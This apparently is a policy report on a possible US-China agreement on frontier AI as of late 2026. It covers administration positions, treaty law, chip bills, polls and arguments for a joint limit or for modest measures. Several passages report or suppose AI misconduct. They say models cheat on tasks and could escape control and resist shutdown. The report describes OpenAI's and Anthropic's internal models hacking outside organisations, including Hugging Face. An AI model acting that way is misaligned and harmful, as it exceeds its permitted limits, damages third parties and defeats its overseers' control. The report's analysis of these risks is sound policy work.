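Trump declined to choose between Bessent and Lutnick. He told reporters that one wanted friendship with China and the other a "blow-up", and that he understood both sides, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. He conceded that Lutnick "might have delayed" action against Megaspeed, but thought Lutnick did so to avoid a blow-up with Beijing. Bessent played down the rift after Shenzhen and told CNBC that everyone was following the president's instructions, AsiaOne reported.

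Bessent, who represents Washington in the AI safety talks, is also one of the administration's strongest advocates of keeping chips from China. He sees the two roles as compatible because he wants to reduce American exposure to China without cutting off trade. Chinese officials who suspect the US of trying to contain China may find the combination harder to accept. Bessent and Lutnick disagree about how hard to press China, but neither has publicly suggested that American companies should build AI more slowly, so their disagreement matters less to the proposals in this report than it seems.

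### What the administration accepts and rejects

| Measure | Stated position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sharing testing methods and incident alerts with China | Accepts |
| Human involvement in major military action | Accepts, according to Bessent, but with no published text |
| Joint safety rules with China | Accepts in principle if they are "moderate", with no known terms |
| AI rules made by a global body | Rejects |
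| Slowing or capping American development | Rejects |
| Selling advanced chips to China | Allows some older chips under licence |

The administration's position is less consistent than the table suggests. Trump's opposition to "anything to control" AI is inconsistent with joint guardrails unless they impose very little control. He also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. But four days earlier, BIS had exempted American companies from the new licences for five foreign countries, and the 2025 Action Plan aimed to spread American AI among allies.

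Trump's position on chips also leaves room for bargaining. He told reporters that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would accept selling none, but pointed out that China would then make its own. When he defended Lutnick, he treated enforcement partly as a question of good relations with Beijing. He might therefore ease some chip controls in exchange for a deal he liked, even if the Treasury objected. That would remove one Chinese objection to a joint limit, but American companies would still have to accept the limit.

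The fit score should give more weight to the administration's repeated statements about keeping the lead than to one unexplained remark about guardrails. A proposal that would slow or cap American development contradicts the administration's position, whether the agreement is formal or informal. Trump has said he wants a bilateral agreement, so proposing one does not by itself conflict with that position. It is unclear whether the administration would accept binding safety standards that apply to both countries without limiting the pace of development. Trump's "moderate regulations" could include them, but nobody in his administration has said so.

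## Congress, US law and public opinion

If Trump and Xi put their "joint guardrails" in writing, Trump could sign the text the same day. The legal form he chose would determine whether his signature bound the United States. In most cases, only Congress could make the agreement binding on frontier AI companies.

### Four legal forms

| Form | Who must consent in the United States | What it binds |
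|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators voting | The country, under international law; companies usually only after Congress passes a further law |
| Congressional–executive agreement | The president and a majority in both chambers | The country, and companies if the act says so |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | The country, under international law; companies only where an existing law gives the president power over them |
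| Political commitment | The president | Nobody, legally |

A treaty commits the country, but courts can rarely enforce it against a private firm. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty promise has no force in domestic courts until Congress passes a law to carry it out, unless the promise is meant to take effect directly. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Congress took another eighteen months to pass the act that opened private chemical plants to international inspectors and made it a crime for individuals to produce the weapons. An AI treaty would also need a law of this kind, because companies train nearly all frontier models.

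A congressional–executive agreement can combine the two steps in one act. Presidents mostly use this form for trade deals, but Richard Nixon also used it in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers. It needs fewer Senate votes than a treaty, but usually 60 rather than a simple majority, because of the filibuster.

A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own powers over diplomacy and the armed forces. It would suit the incident channel or a promise about military AI, because the president can order officials and officers to comply, but it can't create new duties for companies. Existing laws give him some power over companies. In 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report very large training runs, though Trump revoked that order in January 2025. But reporting a training run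 is a much lighter duty than cancelling one, and a company ordered to stop training would have a strong case in court. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 is a further obstacle. It bars the executive from committing the country to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress, and its drafters would not have considered whether an AI model is an armament.

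Political commitments are the quickest to make and to abandon. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were both made as political commitments, and Trump left the Iran deal in 2018 without asking Congress.

Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump did from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Senate approval would therefore show Beijing that an agreement had broad American support, but wouldn't guarantee that it would last. The domestic law that carries out an agreement would last longer, because a president can't repeal a statute alone. Any joint limit on what private companies may train would almost certainly need such a law, whatever form the agreement took.

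### Two Senate votes

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear test explosions. Bill Clinton signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and 67 needed. Only four Republicans voted for it. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. The country had stopped testing in 1992 and did not resume after the Senate rejected the treaty. China also signed it but never ratified it.

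New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, did better in the Senate. Barack Obama signed it in April 2010, and the Senate approved it on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 65 needed because three senators were absent. Thirteen Republicans voted in favour, after Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. American and Russian inspectors had also been counting each other's missiles since the 1990s, so Obama was asking senators to continue a familiar practice, whereas an AI treaty would have no such history.

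Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027. If every senator voted and every Democrat agreed, an AI treaty would need 11 Republican votes, and a congressional–executive agreement would need four to get past a filibuster. Obama won more than 11 Republican votes for a treaty in a Senate of similar balance. A Republican president might win them more easily, as Ronald Reagan did in 1988 when the Senate approved his missile treaty with Moscow by 93 to 5. The Senate's party balance therefore doesn't rule out a treaty that Trump wanted. The obstacle is that he hasn't asked for one, and many of the senators he would need have spent the autumn trying to cut China off from American chips.

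### Laws that already limit cooperation

Since 2011, Congress has included the Wolf Amendment in its annual spending laws. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress can authorise exceptions, and either agency can also go ahead if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of leaking sensitive technology.

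The amendment does not cover the Treasury, so Bessent can run his dialogue without an exemption. It does restrict the science office, which advises the president on AI. John Holdren, then its director, met Chinese officials in May 2011 despite the new clause. Congress's spending watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that he had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. The Justice Department had argued a few weeks earlier that Congress could not use a spending law to stop the president's diplomacy. Funding an institution differs from holding a meeting, however, and Congress could attach a similar clause to any agency that a shared laboratory needed.

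The deemed-export rules are easier to change. An American company generally needs a licence to show controlled technology or source code to a Chinese citizen in the United States if it would need one to send the same material to China. The rules exempt permanent residents, published work and most basic research, but a company could still need a licence to show a visiting Chinese engineer an unreleased chip design. The Commerce Department can grant licences or rewrite the rules without Congress, so the rules would not stop a president who had decided to cooperate.

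### The chip bills of 2025 and 2026

Congress is close to putting much of US chip policy into statute. Three bills would do most of the work, as described in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) and by Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell range, restricts remote access to advanced chips and gives Congress more oversight of exports |
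| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Presses allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, then applies US controls to their companies if talks fail |

None of the three measures was law in early December. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include them in the final annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so their chances are good, though the administration can still lobby for changes. In 2025 Nvidia got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed at this stage with White House support.

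Eastland says the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Trump already opposes selling Blackwells to China, so either version would change little at first. The ban would matter more in a negotiation, because a president can relax a regulation in return for Chinese concessions but can't do the same with a statute unless Congress has included a waiver. The bill could also provide a firm legal basis for the Commerce Department's new remote-access rule, which may lack one.

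Senator Josh Hawley's bill to decouple the two countries' AI industries, introduced in January 2025, would ban trade in AI technology with China and prohibit Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions. This would make most joint safety research a crime. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

### Why both parties want to look tough

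Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, who agree on little else, both sponsor the AI Overwatch Act. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to succeed him, both want chip restrictions in the defence bill.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped as of May.

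Even without the scandal, senators would have political reasons to prefer a chip ban to an agreement with Beijing. A ban hurts a few companies, and few voters will notice the lost sales, but a senator who votes for an agreement shares the blame if China cheats. The public also favors restrictions on technology, though not on everything. In a poll reported in OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), 7 in 10 wanted to ban US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. But 7 in 10 also wanted lower tariffs on China if it bought more American farm goods, and 53 percent opposed limiting the number of Chinese students.

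Some of the strongest supporters of a worldwide ban on superintelligence also favour export controls, because they see the controls as a way to stop anyone from building it. So a politician who wants to keep chips from China doesn't necessarily want to race China.

### The midterms and the bill to ban superintelligence

Democrats took both chambers of Congress from the Republicans on 3 November 2026. They flipped nine Senate seats, their biggest midterm gain in that chamber since 1958, which gave them a 56 to 44 majority, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. They also won at least 259 of the 435 House seats. One of the last undecided House races, in Minnesota, went to a recount, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*.

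AI was an issue in the campaign, but it's hard to say how much it mattered. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But an Associated Press analysis, published by WSVN as *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, attributes the Democrats' win to high prices, the Iran war and concerns about corruption. Voters who were angry about a nearby data centre may also have no opinion on a treaty with China.

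Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona treats the result as a mandate to go much further. She wants Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on artificial superintelligence at the top of their agenda from the first day of the new Congress, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In late November she wrote that action "can't wait until 2027", VOA reported.

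Ansari helped introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar in September, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version. The House bill would pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a level that analysts think OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 2023. Developers could not train or modify such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations.

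It also defines superintelligence more broadly than researchers usually do. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American pause would begin even without an agreement or China's participation. Sanders has separately asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'*. Such a treaty would be much closer to the coordinated pause that campaigners propose.

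Both bills were still in committee when The Standard described them, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. The election improves the bills' chances of a hearing far more than their chances of becoming law, because Trump has promised to veto Democratic bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat supported the ban, its sponsors would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Congress also cannot make a president negotiate with China.

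Many members who worry about AI want milder measures. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to reduce the dangers without giving up American leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a bill that would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. If China adopted similar rules, such laws could become parallel measures, which each country takes without an agreement while learning from the other.

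### What the polls asked

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. Of those surveyed, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Sixty-three percent of Republicans considered competing with other countries highly important, compared with 36 percent of Democrats.

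*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published by Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what US companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down for the same purpose. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that another 14 percent preferred the current pace and 5 percent a faster one, and that 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China. Many respondents must therefore want both to slow down and to compete.

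When pollsters make people choose, the answers depend heavily on the wording:

- Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose care, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. That option did not mention falling behind.
- A Politico poll from September 2026 did mention it. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, who gives no sample size.
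- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* also stated the cost. In its April 2026 survey of voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

Support for an outright ban looks weaker. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no regulation. Respondents could choose among competing approaches to oversight, including a middle option that a yes-or-no question on a ban would not offer.

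There is little polling on an agreement with China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned a survey of 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 47 percent strongly supported and 30 percent somewhat supported Trump negotiating an agreement, while 9 percent opposed it. But the question included the claims that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules", keep terrorists from using AI for attacks, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons and ensure that America set the global standard. It did not mention any limit on American companies. The result suggests that Republican voters would support a deal on Trump's terms, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would support one that restrained both sides.

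Trust is a bigger problem for a mutual limit. In an older survey by the conservative America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI. The trade-off questions are about the United States slowing down and perhaps falling behind, so they don't measure this distrust. A mutual limit with inspections would remove some of the fear of falling behind, but its supporters would have to persuade the public that the inspections worked.

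## The case for ambitious agreements

Most advocates of a joint limit concede that neither government wants one yet, but they start from what it would take to remove the danger. They argue that advanced AI could escape its makers' control and harm every country, whoever built it. Neither the United States nor China will stop alone, they say, because each expects the other to carry on. They conclude that only a limit on both countries can remove the danger.

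The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence (used in this section only in the research sense), has gone furthest in turning the case for an agreement into a plan. Four of its researchers drafted a complete agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They admit that the political will for it does not exist. They also admit that it would end the United States' lead, give up some of AI's benefits and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but they think a race would be worse.

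### From loss of control to a joint limit

Developers train a modern AI system by automatically adjusting billions of numbers rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that companies still can't stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from cheating on tasks. Controlling a system smarter than its makers should be harder. Such a system could be dangerous without being hostile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.

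Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, and there is no track record to check them against. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. Proponents think this uncertainty is enough to justify an ambitious agreement. Scher and colleagues call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

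If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one decides the outcome for everyone. Competition also makes cautious developers less careful. Rendall and colleagues quote Alexandr Wang and two co-authors, who warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

A country that paused AI development alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. An agreement between the two countries would last longer, but without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI therefore wants Washington and Beijing to lead a worldwide halt, and expects other countries to join once they understand the danger. But governments may have other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals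 a widening US-China divide* reports that in the consultations before this summer's UN dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety.

MIRI argues that strict safety rules wouldn't be enough to let development continue, because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and so a regulator or an international standards body wouldn't know what to require.

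### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of racing often say that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all others, so the United States should build it first. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate, and try to show that this undermines the case for racing.

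If superintelligence could defeat any army and disable any nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the United States built it, perhaps with cyberweapons, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. If Chinese spies could steal the results, the United States would gain no lead, and if they couldn't, Beijing would have more reason to attack. A country that succeeded despite these risks would have a system stronger than its army, built in a hurry and possibly beyond its control. If the system did obey, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own democracy as easily as a foreign enemy.

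Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears being left behind. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so agreements tend to collapse. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With these numbers, a government does better by holding back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same, so an agreement could survive even if inspectors missed a lot.

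That result depends heavily on the illustration's score of zero for being at the mercy of a superintelligent rival, which makes it barely worse than a race. People who want to race regard that outcome as a national catastrophe. If it scores minus 10 instead, a government has to be about 58 percent sure that the other side will comply, and inspections have to be much better.

The argument also works only on governments that expect superintelligence to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman accept that most US policymakers wanted a general technological lead, which is a different aim. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence because they expect a project to build it to be separate from the ordinary economy. So far,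 though, the most advanced systems have come from companies that sell them to the public, and an inspector might struggle to separate the product from the dangerous project.

### When pausing serves a country's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a selfish government would pause. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which in 2023 called for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

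In their model, which other researchers have not yet peer reviewed, two countries each choose to race or pause. If a country that races wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control. For evenly matched countries, with everything going to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give these results:

| How bad losing control is, compared with how good winning safely is | What the two countries do |
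|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| More than about 8.9 times | Each pauses even if the other races |

An agreement makes a difference only in the middle row, where each government needs reassurance about the other. Anyone who takes extinction seriously will probably consider 1.6 a low threshold. But the country that is behind has more reason to cut corners, since that is its best chance of winning. The further behind it is, the closer its threshold for joining a pause gets to 4.2. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same danger and leave differing beliefs for later work, although a real negotiation would probably depend on them.

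### What each proposal assumes

The four proposals draw on different parts of the general argument, and each needs a further assumption to work.

| Proposal | The part it relies on most | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control treaty | Neither country will stop alone | Each can check that the other complies |
| Compute cap | Only a joint limit removes the danger | Dangerous systems need a lot of compute |
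| Coordinated pause | Developers could lose control of advanced AI | Researchers can use the extra time to solve the problem |
| Shared frontier laboratory | One developer's failure would harm everyone | A developer without rivals could keep control |

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combined two of these ideas early on in a draft treaty that borrowed from those on nuclear and chemical weapons. The campaign group ControlAI published a plan called *A Narrow Path* in 2024, which Katzke and Futerman cite as an example of a call for a worldwide moratorium.

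Proponents disagree most about the shared laboratory. If competition is the main reason developers would lose control, merging the projects would remove much of the danger. MIRI thinks the problem is that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, in which case even a single careful laboratory would fail.

### Why Beijing might agree

Besides Xi's calls for human control of AI, proponents point to the Chinese Communist Party's self-interest. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that the party wants above all to stay in power, and that an AI system causing chaos across China could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it can manage Chinese laboratories, but it can't manage an American company that rushes out a dangerous model to please investors.

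This is a plausible guess about the party's thinking, and it gives Beijing a good reason to want American companies to slow down, but a weaker reason to slow China down as well. Before the September talks, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV said that Washington must first prove that any rules bind its own companies. It also called for a distinction between genuine security threats and "merely technological competition", and raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of the most harmful capabilities. A limit on those capabilities might meet these conditions, but Beijing would see a general freeze as a competitive tactic.

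Chinese officials respond to American warnings. In mid-September, after several people at US laboratories spoke publicly about AI killing everyone, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In the same statement, he said China puts equal emphasis on development and security.

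### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists have gone much further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought senior researchers together in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who heads Tsinghua University's AI college, signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed the last two.

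In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines, including a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice they asked for a way to enforce the red lines. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system won't cross one, and an international body would set standards and commit to verification methods. Countries could refuse market access to those that didn't comply, according to the statement in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists called this body an initial step and said states would eventually "need to go further". In Shanghai they returned to the danger of AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

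The dialogues show that prominent experts in both countries can agree on what to forbid, which makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a purely Western worry. But these are Track 2 (unofficial) talks, and the scientists signed under their academic titles, so the agreement isn't evidence that Beijing would accept inspectors.

The United States and China have both taken part in less ambitious efforts. According to China Daily, both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised potentially catastrophic risks from AI. China also nominated a member of the expert panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and the report does not endorse any policy.

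### How far the incidents of 2026 moved governments

When critics call these proposals unrealistic, proponents reply that governments change their positions when they start to see a danger differently. They can point to the US government's shift this year. In May, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) described Mythos as an apparent turning point, after which an administration hostile to regulation considered reviewing new models before release. According to the Center for American Progress, by September the administration had set up what amounted to a secret licensing system. It had also used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks.

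In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By mid-September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

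So the danger did change policy, but towards controlling releases at home and exchanging warnings with China. Both companies paused some training and then largely resumed it. On 8 September, well after the hacks, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress sees some hope in this objection, because it might disappear if China cooperated, but concedes that Washington might find another reason not to pause.

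Governments' alarm about AI can also fade. Roussel and colleagues count Biden's 2023 order on AI as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of the technology, but Trump has since revoked the order.

### Would a joint limit remove the danger?

The argument's last step is its weakest, and some people who share the fear of superintelligence don't accept it. Rendall and colleagues agree that a race could end in catastrophe. But they expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, and limiting large computing projects would then do little to prevent it. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, and worry that American talk of a race could start one.

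MIRI responds by proposing to restrict research as well as compute, and to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This would close much of the gap but make the agreement far more intrusive. Governments would have to police what scientists study, possibly for decades, and each would want to know what the other's scientists were doing.

A more modest reply is stronger. Even a limit that eventually fails would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI, and without one they might have only a few years. This is a good reason to want a limit, but it concedes that a limit may not remove the danger. It also narrows a limit's advantage over smaller measures, because some of those might give researchers more time too.

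Slow negotiations are also a problem. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls that when he was Biden's national security adviser, it took more than a year of talks to agree on the single sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, even though hardly anyone would dispute it. He expects AI to be harder to verify than missiles because inspectors can't count algorithms. Proponents can answer that those talks came before the incidents of 2026, and that Trump and Xi took only four months to get from agreeing on a dialogue to agreeing on an incident channel, which required neither to give up any AI development.

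## The case for modest measures, and the case against any deal

Some experts think Washington and Beijing can manage only modest measures for now, such as the incident channel, that leave both countries free to keep building. They still consider such measures worth having. Other critics reject any joint limit because they expect China to cheat or the United States to throw away its lead. Both groups doubt that a treaty would work, but supporters of small steps want more contact with Beijing, while opponents of any deal would rather cut off China's access to chips.

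### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) argues for what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, shares much of the fear behind the ambitious proposals. He writes that even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. But he thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and he expects the most important decisions to be made within each country. He therefore proposes that each government make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and that the two share some of what they learn.

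The two countries would share warnings about new threats and methods for detecting and reducing dangerous capabilities. Sheehan particularly wants them to compare how they test whether a model can discover a new pathogen or evade its operator's control. They would also explain their safety rules to each other. He thinks American officials could learn from China's system of mandatory registration and testing without adopting the parts that conflict with free speech. The official dialogue would handle the sensitive subjects, and Track 2 talks could cover the rest.

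Some safety techniques also make a model more capable. Sheehan suggests that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. Nobody can yet measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to argue over each technique.

Sheehan also hopes that talking will stop each side from assuming the worst about the other. An American official can't verify a Chinese counterpart's claim to take a risk seriously, but a long conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. That is useful to know, but a government can understand a danger well and still accept it to avoid falling behind.

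Sheehan insists that the talks must not trade more chips for more safety from China, because he doubts that anyone would do safety work well as a grudging concession. But relief from the chip controls is one of the few things that might persuade Beijing to limit its own AI. Ruling out that trade makes the talks easier to start, but it also gives up the best offer Washington could make.

### An exchange without bargaining

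MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, turn Sheehan's idea into an agenda. They start with three kinds of risk: cyberattacks; biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and errors, such as faulty code or bad recommendations, that could cripple critical infrastructure. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test for these risks before releasing a model and how they reduce them. Topics would include red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and ways to keep a model inside a safe environment. Either side might also contact the other between meetings about urgent events.

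MacCarthy and Schonander would have the talks avoid chip controls, Chinese access to the latest American models, and American pressure on China to stop releasing open models. Red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. They therefore reject a suggestion by Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, that the talks aim for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.

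Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that neither country made its promise depend on the other's, and that the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. But Sullivan recalls that the sentence took more than a year of talks, which suggests that even this kind of statement can involve hard bargaining.

The Center for American Progress has a similar list but wants it to lead to stronger commitments. Its five proposed deliverables for the dialogue include an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a working group on testing, and an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" that would oblige the two countries to slow frontier development in future. Agreeing on the definition would impose no immediate burden on either side, but it would give a later US president and Xi a trigger for a pause.

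A May 2026 paper from the think tank RAND, summarised in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), treats future cooperation as contingency planning. It assumes that the United States benefits from keeping cooperation with China possible, and proposes five lines of work to that end. An official who opposes a deal today could accept that assumption, because a serious accident might change the politics faster than experts could design an agreement from scratch.

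### The missing agencies

An exchange needs people who understand the models and can commit their governments. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the agencies that know how to test frontier models have little power and the powerful ones know too little about testing.

Most of the US government's expertise in testing AI models is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models, but CAISI can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. The Treasury, which leads the talks, has a small staff for the job and has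 done little work on AI.

China's Foreign Ministry represents the country in AI talks but can't direct the agencies that regulate the internet, plan industry or protect state security. CAISI's closest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that doesn't evaluate models itself, though some of its members do.

The one earlier attempt at such talks, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little, and accounts differ on why. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade. Asia Society says both delegations were generalists without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. Either way, announcing the talks at a summit was not enough to keep them going.

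Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and end in several loosely connected arrangements. Expert bodies would compare evaluations, senior officials would supervise them, and the governments would agree on narrow confidence-building measures. These would begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse and extend to self-improving AI and loss of control only in the most optimistic case. Cybersecurity is an awkward place to begin, because American officials accuse China of hacking US infrastructure. Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be easier, since neither government wants third parties to get such weapons.

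The shortage of agencies is an even bigger problem for a compute cap or a pause, which would need inspectors and enforcement as well as talks. But governments can build agencies when they want to. By September the US administration had in effect begun secretly licensing frontier models, so the US shortage has probably eased.

### Two searches for common ground

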